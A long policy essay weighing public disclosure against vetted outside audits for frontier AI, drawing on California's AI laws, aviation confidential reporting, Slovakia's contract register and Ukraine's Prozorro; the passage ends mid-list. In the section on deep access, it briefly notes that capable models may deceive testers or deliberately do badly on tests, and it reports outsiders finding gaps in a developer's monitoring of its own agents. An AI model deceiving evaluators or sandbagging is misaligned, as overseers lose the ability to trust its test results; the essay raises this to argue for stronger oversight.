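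Hospital report cards offer stronger evidence that publishing records can distort behavior. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite Dranove and colleagues, who found that published ratings made providers reluctant to treat severely ill patients. They also found higher costs and worse outcomes, especially for the sickest patients. Other studies found better care, but it is hard to separate real improvement from a change in who gets treated. Engineers at AI companies who expect strangers to read their logs might similarly move candid discussion into unrecorded calls.

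### When disclosure works

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) offer the main reply to the sceptics, though they share much of the sceptics' pessimism. In *Full Disclosure*, they analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, but they also tried to explain the successes. They study targeted transparency, which gives particular users particular facts for a purpose. Open-government laws are different, as *Targeted Transparency* (2022) explains, because they cover all records and do not single out the most useful ones. Radical transparency for AI would resemble open-government laws.

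A brief from the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, describes an "action cycle" in which users learn a new fact and change their behaviour, and the discloser notices and changes its conduct to regain an advantage. The cycle is likely to work only if the information becomes part of everyday decisions on both sides. It has to reach users when they are choosing, and their choices have to matter to the discloser.

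Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County fit this description well. They are the opening example of *What Makes Transparency Work?* (2009), a chapter of *Full Disclosure*. Public inspectors check the kitchens, and restaurants display a grade in the window, which customers understand at once. A restaurant cannot choose its own grade, and it loses money if enough customers eat elsewhere. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that the grades seem to have influenced customers and improved hygiene. They allow that simple information can work, but expect lawmakers to keep adding to it until it is no longer simple. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many other cases in which disclosure appears to succeed.

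Few AI records have natural users of this kind. Someone choosing a chatbot will probably compare price and quality. They have little personal reason to switch over a slightly higher risk of catastrophe described in a system card, since most of the harm would fall on other people. A driver in Amsterdam who reads about the city's parking software cannot choose a different system. California's yearly summary of incidents will be anonymised, so customers could not use it to avoid the company responsible.

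The theory does identify some people who are more likely to use published records. A bank buying an AI model could make certain test results a condition of the contract, and an insurer could use them to set premiums. Competitors might also read the records, although they may want trade secrets more than safety. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, it argued that rivals would be the ones to benefit. A city could print a link to the relevant register entry on each automated parking fine, so that drivers would see it when deciding whether to appeal. For most other records, the theory predicts that publication will achieve little unless organisations such as newspapers or watchdog groups routinely read them.

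### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that supporters of disclosure treat every failure as a reason to disclose more, so no result can prove them wrong. Sceptics should also state what would change their minds: evidence that people often use published records, make real discoveries from them, and bring about corrections that would not otherwise have happened.

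Page views are weak evidence of use, because they include visits from search engines, people who arrive by accident and companies looking for customers. Stronger evidence would be that people outside the publishing organisation regularly opened individual records to check them, and kept doing so after the novelty wore off. A real discovery is a confirmed fault that the publisher had not already pointed out. If readers also found things the publisher had tried to obscure, that would be evidence against the claim that publishers control what outsiders learn.

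Corrections are the hardest effect to attribute to publication. An agency may cancel a bad contract after a newspaper story even though its own auditors were about to cancel it. Researchers can check who raised the problem first, or compare agencies that published with similar ones that didn't. The comparison should cover overall conduct as well as individual corrections, because publication may also deter misconduct. If agencies that publish behave no better than those that don't, the sceptics are right that publication doesn't lead to effective oversight, even if many people read the records.

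## The case for giving a few outsiders deep access

Several of the sceptics' complaints are about developers writing their own records. A developer describes its own tests in a system card, and readers usually cannot tell what it left out. Supporters of vetted access would send a few qualified outsiders into the company to read confidential documents, question staff and examine models before release. Much of what these outsiders saw would stay secret, so the public would have to rely on their conclusions.

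*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed version of this proposal. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. That access would include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

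Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to get worse. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or sell them only to certain customers, and outsiders who test the public product would then not be testing those models. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

Interviews can uncover problems that no document records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and "assurance" also examines how its staff produce them. The researchers argue that audits of AI have rarely led to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. They tried their method, which includes interviews with everyone from managers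 to users, on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. This is early evidence, since they were testing their own method on systems much simpler than a frontier model.

Deep access gives up numbers in return for depth. In the earlier example, 200 outsiders who each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden training run had an 87 per cent chance between them. Five auditors would do equally well if access to code, logs and staff raised each one's chance to one in three:

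1 − (1 − 1/3)^5 ≈ 0.87

Both figures depend on the readers working independently. Five auditors who see only the files the company picked could all miss the same thing.

Some evidence suggests that deep access leads to corrections. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release. In October 2026 METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it had extended the monitoring. These developers had all agreed to the tests, though, and companies that invite testers are probably more willing than others to act on the findings.

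### Trust but verify

California's approach to AI combines publication with checks of this kind. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts from universities and a think tank to advise on frontier AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, but somebody independent could check their claims. The report describes transparency as necessary for accountability but often insufficient. One reason is that developers can publish only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own models.

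Another reason comes from the energy industry, where companies did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about their products' effects on the climate. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessors could have given decision-makers better evidence.

They do not want auditors to replace public disclosure. They think policy should often favour publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. They would restrict access to each piece of information according to the damage it could do. The first three rows of the table follow their principles, and the last follows the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

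| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of risks, and facts that competitors already know | The public |
| Details of a specific vulnerability | People able to fix it, before anyone else |
| Sensitive commercial information | Government, if it can keep the information secure |
| An auditor's full report | The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary or redacted version |

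Bommasani and colleagues list three strengths of third-party evaluation: thousands of people are willing to do it, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. Only the last clearly carries over to a small team of approved auditors. The first two support letting many people test models, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want a "safe harbor", a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbor in an open letter in March 2024.

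The Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53 adds an argument about timing. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they regulate early but may leave society exposed if they wait. Under "trust but verify", officials collect evidence from companies now and use it to write better rules later.

That works only if somebody verifies the evidence. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to do so, which would leave enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism seems fair, because the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but SB 53 does not set up routine inspections to compare them with a company's own files. Ziosi and colleagues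 also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Why people may report more in confidence

The person who made a mistake often knows more about it than any investigator, but may stay quiet if they could lose their job for reporting it. American aviation has a long-running scheme to deal with this. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

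The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. Bommasani and colleagues note that NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA and collects the reports in confidence.

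Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports with NASA. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and returns a dated slip to the person who filed it as proof of filing. Federal regulations forbid the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone. The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so reports about them aren't protected.

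The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar data. It can then record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.

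A simple model shows how the waiver changes a pilot's incentives. Let S be the cost of the sanction and d the chance that the FAA discovers the error without a report. A pilot who stays silent expects to lose d × S. A pilot who confesses without protection loses S, so the confession costs an extra

(1 − d) × S

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because a pilot who reports loses nothing and avoids the expected loss of d × S. If a suspension would cost $20,000 and the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the error, reporting without the waiver costs the pilot $18,000 more than staying silent would on average, while reporting with it saves $2,000.

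The programme has received more than two million reports since 1976, with around 100,000 in a typical recent year. Those figures do not measure how often errors happen, because reporting is voluntary and some people file mainly to protect themselves. They also do not prove that each report made flying safer. But so many people would be very unlikely to describe their own mistakes to an agency that could punish them for it.

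The aviation system is also only a partial argument against publication, because NASA publishes much of what happened without identifying who made the mistake. It puts anonymised reports in a searchable public database, circulates lessons in a newsletter and alerts the authorities to hazards.

California's SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and reports from whistleblowing employees are also exempt from public records requests, according to the copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley. But companies that report incidents get no waiver of penalties comparable to the FAA's. Since companies have to report serious incidents anyway, confidentiality probably helps mainly by making those reports fuller, and perhaps by leading companies to report more borderline cases.

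Anonymity would also be harder in AI. A near miss at a busy airport could involve any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a few technical details might identify which one had an incident. The aviation model therefore suits individual engineers better than companies. If the law protected them from dismissal, engineers who disabled a safeguard by mistake could safely report it to a body outside the company. A blanket waiver for companies would be harder to defend, since they can choose to run large risks for profit.

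### Security and trade secrets

Publishing some records would directly cause harm. A test report that explains how to get round a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. An auditor could read those details on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, they suggest that an AI system could analyse it and give the auditor only a summary.

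Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a developer that published its training methods would give them to every competitor. The AI Futures Project, which favours publication, accepts that many algorithms would also leak to secret projects. Companies already show valuable secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems, and they could give a few outsiders confidential access to AI records in the same way.

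But companies have an incentive to exaggerate both dangers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that general descriptions of a risk rarely help attackers, especially if someone has already demonstrated it in other models. They also reject "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy to protect a flawed system. Their argument supports withholding particular details, such as a page of instructions for an attack, but not the whole test report that contains them.

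Auditors create security risks of their own. One who works for several developers learns the secrets of each and would be an attractive target for spies. Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in auditors working for several developers, because they can compare companies and spread good practices.

### The institutions California is building

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a class of "independent verification organizations", private or nonprofit auditors whose expertise the state has recognised (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must write approval criteria that consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. It must also develop procedures for suspending auditors for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

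The scheme is voluntary for developers. An approved verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any particular company.

Developers might still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final version removes much of that risk, but it also removes much of developers' incentive to take part.

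The second law, AB 1405, creates the compulsory register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes.

Newsom then tried to speed things up with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The order requires the agency to finish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to complete the first steps towards the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories and having them check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

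The Governor of California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as at release. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

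None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The proposed Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

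### Who chooses the auditors, and who checks them

The company now usually decides which outsiders get access and what they may examine. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Cotra reports, for example, that in an earlier project METR had to justify each question before companies would answer it. A developer with a well-behaved model but a weak security team could invite experts to test only the model, then truthfully announce that it had passed an independent assessment.

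Compulsory audits can have the same defect if legislators define them badly. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The group warns that poorly designed assessments could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

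A legal right of access would reduce the company's control, and the European Union has taken a step toward one. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can issue a formal alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts do not need the company's invitation, though they rely on the Commission to follow up.

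Reviewers who rely on a company's goodwill also have a reason to be gentle, because a harsh report may mean no access to the next model. The pressure grows when the company also pays the auditor, or supplies computing credits, as OpenAI did for METR's August 2026 investigation of its agents. SB 813 allows an assessed company to pay its verifier at market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result.

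That rule does not protect an auditor from losing future business. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a damning report lowers the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million, even if the developer pays this year's fee in full. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors, and experimenting with other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could, for example, collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors itself.

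*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. There are so few experts that the same people might often have to assess former or future employers. For example, the Carnegie study's list of contributors records that Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic, that one adviser has joined OpenAI, and that one of the writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves is improper. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself has authors from METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain work if audits became standard. A long waiting period would protect auditors' independence but make qualified people even harder to find.

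The public can't read the auditors' evidence and often can't read their conclusions either. If an auditor overlooks something important or agrees to keep quiet about it, the public may never find out. Publishing the findings with sensitive details removed would help. A useful report would state what the auditors asked to see, what the company refused, who paid and how long the work took. It should also state when the findings expire, since a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days.

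Outsiders could then compare the report with later incidents, former employees' accounts and other auditors' work, but they still could not repeat the audit. For that reason Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Brundage and colleagues also concede that auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a developer, because the necessary techniques do not exist. Even the strongest audit they recommend for the leading companies in the near term would have to take some of the company's claims on trust.

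## Who read Slovakia's published contracts and what came of it

In 2011 Slovakia began putting nearly all public contracts online for anyone to check, rather than picking a few auditors. By the end of 2014 its ministries, state companies, towns and schools had published about two million.

Slovakia had good reason to publish its contracts. In 2007 its construction ministry advertised a €119.5 million tender only on a notice board in a corridor of its own building, which the public could not enter. The winner was known to have close ties to the leader of a governing party, and more than a year passed before the tender came to light, according to *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia* (Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues, 2016). Slovaks had been able to request government documents since 2000, but they had to suspect that a document existed before they could ask for it.

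Two towns, Šaľa and Martin, had already begun publishing their contracts voluntarily. Corruption was a major issue in the 2010 election, and the new government made publication mandatory nationwide from 1 January 2011. The law set no minimum contract value. Central bodies had to use a new Central Register of Contracts, while municipalities could use their own websites. The register took two months to set up and cost about €20,000.

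### Why the contracts appeared online

Under the new law, a public contract had no force until it was online, and the parties had three months from signing to publish it. In *Shedding Light on Public Contracts*, Bouda, Fadrný and Chatrná (2016) expect this rule to work better than a fine, because a fine requires an authority to notice that a contract is missing and then choose to fine another part of the state. In the neighbouring Czech Republic, regional governments failed to publish roughly a quarter of the procurement contracts they were supposed to in the year to April 2013.

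The Slovak rule works even if no authority is checking, because an unpublished contract is not in force. Suppose a builder signs a €1 million contract with a town and nobody publishes it. If the town refuses to pay, or a new mayor wants to get out of the deal, the builder can't rely on the contract. The builder therefore has a strong reason to check that it is online before starting work. Even a supplier and an official who both want secrecy take a risk, because either could later abandon the deal.

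However, the rule does much more to get contracts online than to make them complete. Transparency International Slovakia, an anti-corruption watchdog, checked almost 1,100 contracts from state companies and municipalities for a 2015 study called *Not in Force Until Published Online*. Almost a fifth had parts missing, often the appendices, and some contracts disappeared or changed without notice, according to a summary in the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). Clare and colleagues cite a count in which 12 per cent of contracts lacked price information, which makes it hard to tell whether the state overpaid.

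Some gaps were legally excusable. The law firm Schoenherr complained in *Publication Duty Endangering the Validity of Contracts* that the law did not specify which business secrets the parties could leave out. The watchdog proposed a small government unit to monitor compliance, but Slovakia still had no such unit in 2016.

### How many people looked

Most figures on the register's readers come from the same 2015 study by Transparency International Slovakia. The group also helps run an unofficial search site for the contracts, so it knows the data well but is not a neutral judge of the reform.

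The best-known figure for readership is 54,000 visits a month. *Once Riddled with Corruption, Slovakia Sets a New Standard for Transparency*, published by Open Society Foundations, a funder of the watchdog, attributes all of these visits to the central register. Clare and colleagues say the figure combines visits to the register and the unofficial site. The Center for Global Development's summary gives about 46,000 visits a month from citizens.

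Visits averaged 1 minute 44 seconds, and only 2 per cent lasted more than ten minutes, which would be about 1,100 long visits a month. Clare and colleagues also give a total of 170,000 long visits, which would be about 3,500 a month if it covers the first four years. Central bodies were publishing about 16,000 contracts a month, so even the higher figure means only one long visit for every four or five new contracts. A fifth of visitors came back, but Mária Žuffová of the Slovak Governance Institute pointed out that many of them could have been officials uploading documents.

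Surveys provide two other popular figures. One is that 480,000 Slovaks have opened a contract since 2011, and the other is that 8 per cent, or 400,000, do so every year. Both seem to come from a poll that the agency FOCUS carried out for the watchdog in early 2015, with face-to-face interviews of 1,010 adults. FOCUS's *Percepcia korupcie na Slovensku* (2015) gives these results, along with those of a similar poll from 2012:

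| Looked online at a public contract or invoice | Ever (January 2012) | Ever (early 2015) | In the previous 12 months (early 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Two to five times | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| More than five times | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Never | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Don't know | 2% | 2% | 2% |

About 480,000 people, or 11 per cent of adults, had ever looked at the published contracts. The 8 per cent figure is also correct, but it covers only those who had looked in the past year. The figure of 400,000, from slides by Šípoš (2016), the watchdog's director, is probably too high. If 11 per cent of adults is 480,000 people, 8 per cent is about 350,000. Šípoš may have applied the percentage to the whole population, including children. The poll also asked about only one year, so it does not support the phrase "every year".

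Between the two polls, the share of adults who had ever looked rose from 9 to 11 per cent, which is within the three-point margin of error. FOCUS concluded that the public remained uninterested, apparently in part because people did not know they could look. The watchdog's estimate of 90,000 heavy users seems to be based on the 2 per cent of respondents, about 20 people, who had looked more than five times.

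Still, 11 per cent of adults is a lot for such dry documents. Only 4 per cent had ever used the older right to request information from a public body. Many of the 11 per cent were presumably just curious about a local purchase, and those who found something wrong might not have told the authorities. In the same poll, only 20 per cent said they would probably or definitely report bribery to the police.

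### Who used the contracts for scrutiny

Journalists were the main users of the published contracts, according to *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, 2020), which draws on the watchdog's statistics and interviews with people involved in the reform. Campaign groups and individuals also checked some contracts, particularly very large ones. Few people used the records systematically, and it is unclear whether businesses used them at all.

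One reason was the format. Many public bodies uploaded scanned pages, which a computer can't search until someone converts them to text, so a reporter could not find everything a company had sold to the state by searching for its name. Many contracts also lacked metadata, separate fields for details such as the supplier and price, so the reporter could not sort them or add up their prices. The register did not link contracts to the original tenders or the later invoices. Public bodies often posted amendments separately from the original contracts, so a reader might find a new price without the old one.

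Some of this may have been deliberate. In November 2011 a Transparency International Slovakia employee complained that some institutions made even basic facts hard to find, and that people who didn't know exactly what to look for would struggle to find one contract among 85,000 (The Slovak Spectator, 2011). In response, Transparency International Slovakia and another watchdog, the Fair-Play Alliance, built their search site. It copied new contracts every night, made their text searchable and let users flag suspicious ones. But according to Clare and colleagues, the time campaigners spent cleaning up the data left them less for investigating.

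Mainstream media mentions of procurement rose 26 per cent, from 1,398 in 2007–2010 to 1,765 in 2011–2014, or about 90 more a year. The register probably caused only part of this increase. In December 2011 tens of thousands of people protested after leaked documents showed politicians and businessmen sharing out kickbacks, and a scandal of that size would have increased coverage of public spending anyway.

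The sources of reporters' leads provide better evidence. Furnas, who studied the reform for the Sunlight Foundation in 2013, found that after it, tips came more often from the public and not just from insiders. Someone who lives near a school may know that its new roof is half the size stated in the contract, which no search of the register would reveal. Casual readers can therefore be useful even if they open only one document, provided they know a journalist or watchdog who will follow it up.

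### Two hospital scandals

In December 2014 Transparency International Slovakia and the newspaper SME exposed catering contracts under which four state hospitals had agreed to pay more than €80 million over ten years. DORA Gastro, which had never won a public tender before, won three of the contracts, and Hospital Catering Solutions won the fourth.

Documents showed that the two companies, which appeared to have bid independently, were linked. The chairman of one was also the general manager of the other, and they had bid together for another public contract. Transparency International's *No such thing as a cheap lunch* (2015) calculated that the hospitals could have saved more than €21 million by buying elsewhere. The assistant to one hospital's director replied that the price included rebuilding the canteen and kitchen, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Suspicious contracts at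 four state run hospitals*.

Large crowds protested in the capital, and within three days the health minister had asked three hospital managers and the ministry's chief of staff to resign. The chief of staff, who had previously worked for a caterer involved in one of the deals, had approved the tenders even though the law required cabinet approval. The ministry promised to publish price comparisons and to cap some prices.

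Cancelling the contracts was harder. The ministry declared them non-existent because of the alleged breach of law, but lawyers warned that they could be difficult to cancel, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Shady CT scanner contract already terminated, caterering deals still active* (2014). In January 2015 the watchdog was still waiting for the formal cancellation. It also wrote that investigators had looked into only a handful of healthcare procurement cases in recent years and that nobody had been brought to justice.

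Published records mattered here because the case depended on comparing companies and prices across several tenders, and a single hospital employee might not have seen the pattern. But finding it took a professional watchdog and a national newspaper, and by then the hospitals had already signed the contracts.

The other scandal, a few weeks earlier, concerned a CT scanner that a hospital in Piešťany had agreed to buy for almost €1.6 million. The Slovak Spectator (2015) reported that an earlier tender had produced an offer of about €1 million, but that the hospital cancelled that tender after officials from Smer, the ruling party, took control. The health minister, the speaker of parliament and the deputy speaker who had headed the hospital's supervisory board all resigned.

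The supplier agreed to end the contract without penalties on either side. Prosecutors charged nine people, and experts put the damage at €471,001. In 2016 the prosecutors dropped all the charges because the experts had compared the price with Czech prices instead of Slovak ones. The prosecutor general's office said its investigation would continue and might lead to new charges, according to Dragu's *To scan or not to scan*.

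Dragu credits a doctor and a nurse at the hospital with raising the alarm about this purchase, so the discovery should not be counted as the work of outside readers. Transparency International Slovakia's study includes what appears to be the same purchase among the abuses that published contracts helped bring to light, and the register may have helped reporters confirm the story. The doctor, Alan Suchánek, later became a member of parliament. In 2016 Prime Minister Robert Fico accused him of having favoured an expensive scanner himself in the earlier tender, which Suchánek denied. The health ministry then kept him off a commission on buying scanners, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Health Committee deals with CT Scanner and its own vice-chair* (2016).

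Smaller cases were sometimes easier to resolve. Public bodies cancelled orders for expensive seafood, cognac and luxury cars after the media noticed the published contracts. Officials can cancel such orders without a court ruling or a dispute with a powerful supplier.

The largest documented saving came before the register existed. In 2007 the construction ministry used the same indoor notice board to find a supplier of legal and publicity services, and signed a nine-year deal worth €120 million. A news outlet discovered the deal nearly a year later. The Fair-Play Alliance then requested the contract and invoices under the old information law, and public pressure forced the minister to cancel the deal in 2009. The cancellation saved more than €100 million, although nobody had been punished by 2015. The register can plausibly help people discover such a deal sooner, but outsiders could get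 a bad contract cancelled without it.

Clare and colleagues quote Peter Kunder of the Fair-Play Alliance, who drew a similar lesson. He considered publication essential but thought the police and courts had become a bigger problem in Slovakia than access to information.

### From seven exemptions to about twenty

Slovak law originally exempted only seven kinds of contract, including employment contracts and those concerning national security or diplomacy. Within a year it exempted about twenty.

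State companies argued that they could not compete if rivals saw their prices. Bratislava's airport claimed that its biggest customer, Ryanair, might leave if the airport had to disclose their agreement. From 2012 state companies had to publish full contracts only for deals outside their core business. For core business deals, they could just list each contract's subject, price and other party. Public broadcasters no longer had to publish artists' contracts, and the highway authority could keep its land purchases private. Mayors, who had complained about a new "digital bureaucracy", no longer had to post copies of orders and receipts.

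Some of these changes were reasonable. Scanning every small receipt is a burden on a village office, and a list of core contracts still lets a reader notice a surprising supplier. But the exemptions removed some of the records most worth reading, such as those of land purchases. A highway authority spends heavily on land, and an insider who knows the planned route can buy plots early and resell them at a profit.

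Nobody seems to have estimated how much spending the Slovak exemptions cover. The Czech Republic, which copied the reform in 2015, gives a rough idea of how much a law requiring "everything" to be published can omit. Bouda and colleagues expected the Czech law to reveal contracts worth more than €12 billion a year, compared with about €35.5 billion without exemptions. The Czech exemptions differ from Slovakia's, and include most small municipalities and the energy company ČEZ.

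Fears that publishing contracts would harm companies or encourage them to collude seem exaggerated. Bouda and colleagues found no sign of either in Slovak tenders. The number of bidders rose after 2010, though procurement also changed in several other ways at the same time.

### Later governments

The government that introduced the register lost a confidence vote in October 2011. Smer had not voted for the reform and had warned that it would create legal uncertainty, but it kept the register after later taking power. By 2015 its interior minister, Robert Kaliňák, was praising online contracts as useful against corruption. Another leading Smer politician, Richard Raši, said he could not remember voting against the reform and that doing so "must have been a mistake".

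The two hospital scandals therefore happened under a party that had first opposed the register and then defended it. The register was cheap and popular, and abolishing it would have looked suspicious. A government could keep it without giving up control of hospital appointments or making prosecutors more effective.

Progress on the register's known defects was slow. Slovakia's 2017–2019 plan for the Open Government Partnership included a commitment on the central register. Reviewers rated this commitment low in ambition and its early results marginal. Another commitment was to create a single place for municipal contracts, so that readers would not have had to search through almost 3,000 local governments. The reviewers found that this commitment had changed nothing.

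A new government in 2020 was more willing to act against officials appointed before it took office. It dismissed the head of the state's emergency reserves, whose agency had signed contracts that campaigners called overpriced. A month later, investigators charged him with taking bribes. VSquare reported that one supplier never returned an advance of almost €4 million. The register may have had little to do with the case, but the case suggests that the response to a questionable contract can depend on who is in power.

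Fico's party is back in government, but the duty to publish contracts appears to have survived. *Preventing corruption and promoting integrity at the sub-national level* (2026), by GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, lists the Freedom of Information Act, which contains that duty, among the laws that apply to Slovak local authorities. The capital, Bratislava, also has its own anti-corruption standards, which cover contract publication, and the mayor reports on them to the city council every year. Bratislava volunteered for GRECO's evaluation, though, so it is probably more open than most Slovak towns.

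National anti-corruption policy has fared worse. The previous policy ran to 2023, and the government did not adopt a new strategy until January 2026. Slovakia has so far carried out 14 per cent of the recommendations from GRECO's latest round, which covered top officials and the police, compared with 50 per cent in the round before. The 14 per cent figure may rise because the process for the latest round is still open.

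Reporters can still learn a lot about government contracts. Kaliňák is now defence minister, and the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, a group of journalists, added up the contracts his ministry had signed with the arms manufacturer CSG. The total was more than €60 billion, compared with about €150 million under the previous five governments combined, according to VSquare's *Did Slovakia's Defense Ministry Bankroll Strnad's Stock Market Debut*. A sum this large presumably includes the maximum value of long-term agreements as well as firm orders.

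The journalists suggested that the contracts may have been meant to impress investors before CSG listed its shares in Amsterdam. They published on 19 February 2026, nearly four weeks after the listing (Sybera, 2026, *Slovak government could have boosted Czechoslovak Group with defence contracts*). Even if they were right, the warning came too late for anyone who had bought shares on the first day.

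## What organised monitors found in contract data and how authorities responded

The Slovak journalists who investigated the defence ministry added up contracts it had already signed. In Ukraine, outsiders can read many tenders while companies are still bidding, when the buyer can still correct a mistake easily. Ukraine also has a network of monitors who report faults to the authorities and record the replies, so their complaints can be followed further than in Slovakia.

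### How Prozorro and Dozorro work

Ukraine's tender system, Prozorro, grew out of the Maidan revolution of 2014, an uprising against corruption under President Viktor Yanukovych. Civic activists and data experts designed it around the slogan "everyone sees everything". A school, ministry or other public buyer announces a tender through one of several private trading platforms, which all feed a central government database. According to *The impact of the Prozorro procurement system on the Ukrainian economy* (Niewiadomska, 2025), the public can see after each step who is bidding, what they offered, their supporting documents and the tender committee's decisions. Niewiadomska works for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which helped fund Prozorro.

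Slovak officials often uploaded a scan of a finished contract. Ukraine's Prozorro runs the tender itself, so a computer can already sort many of the basic facts by price, supplier or number of bidders. But Ukraine's roughly 40,000 public buyers carried out more than 3.6 million procedures in 2024, which produced far more data than anyone could read.

Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group that had helped to create Prozorro, launched Dozorro in November 2016 to organise the reading. In a pilot with six experienced civic groups, some reported after three months that they had monitored 50 purchases and others 2,000, although they had similar staff and money. Some had scrutinised contracts and reported violations, while others had counted every notice they looked at. The Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?*, an account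 by Dozorro's organisers, describes the standard procedure they then introduced:

1. Software lists the tenders with the most worrying risk indicators, along with those that businesses have complained about.
2. A trained monitor picks a tender, studies it and registers the result, choosing any violation from a standard catalogue.
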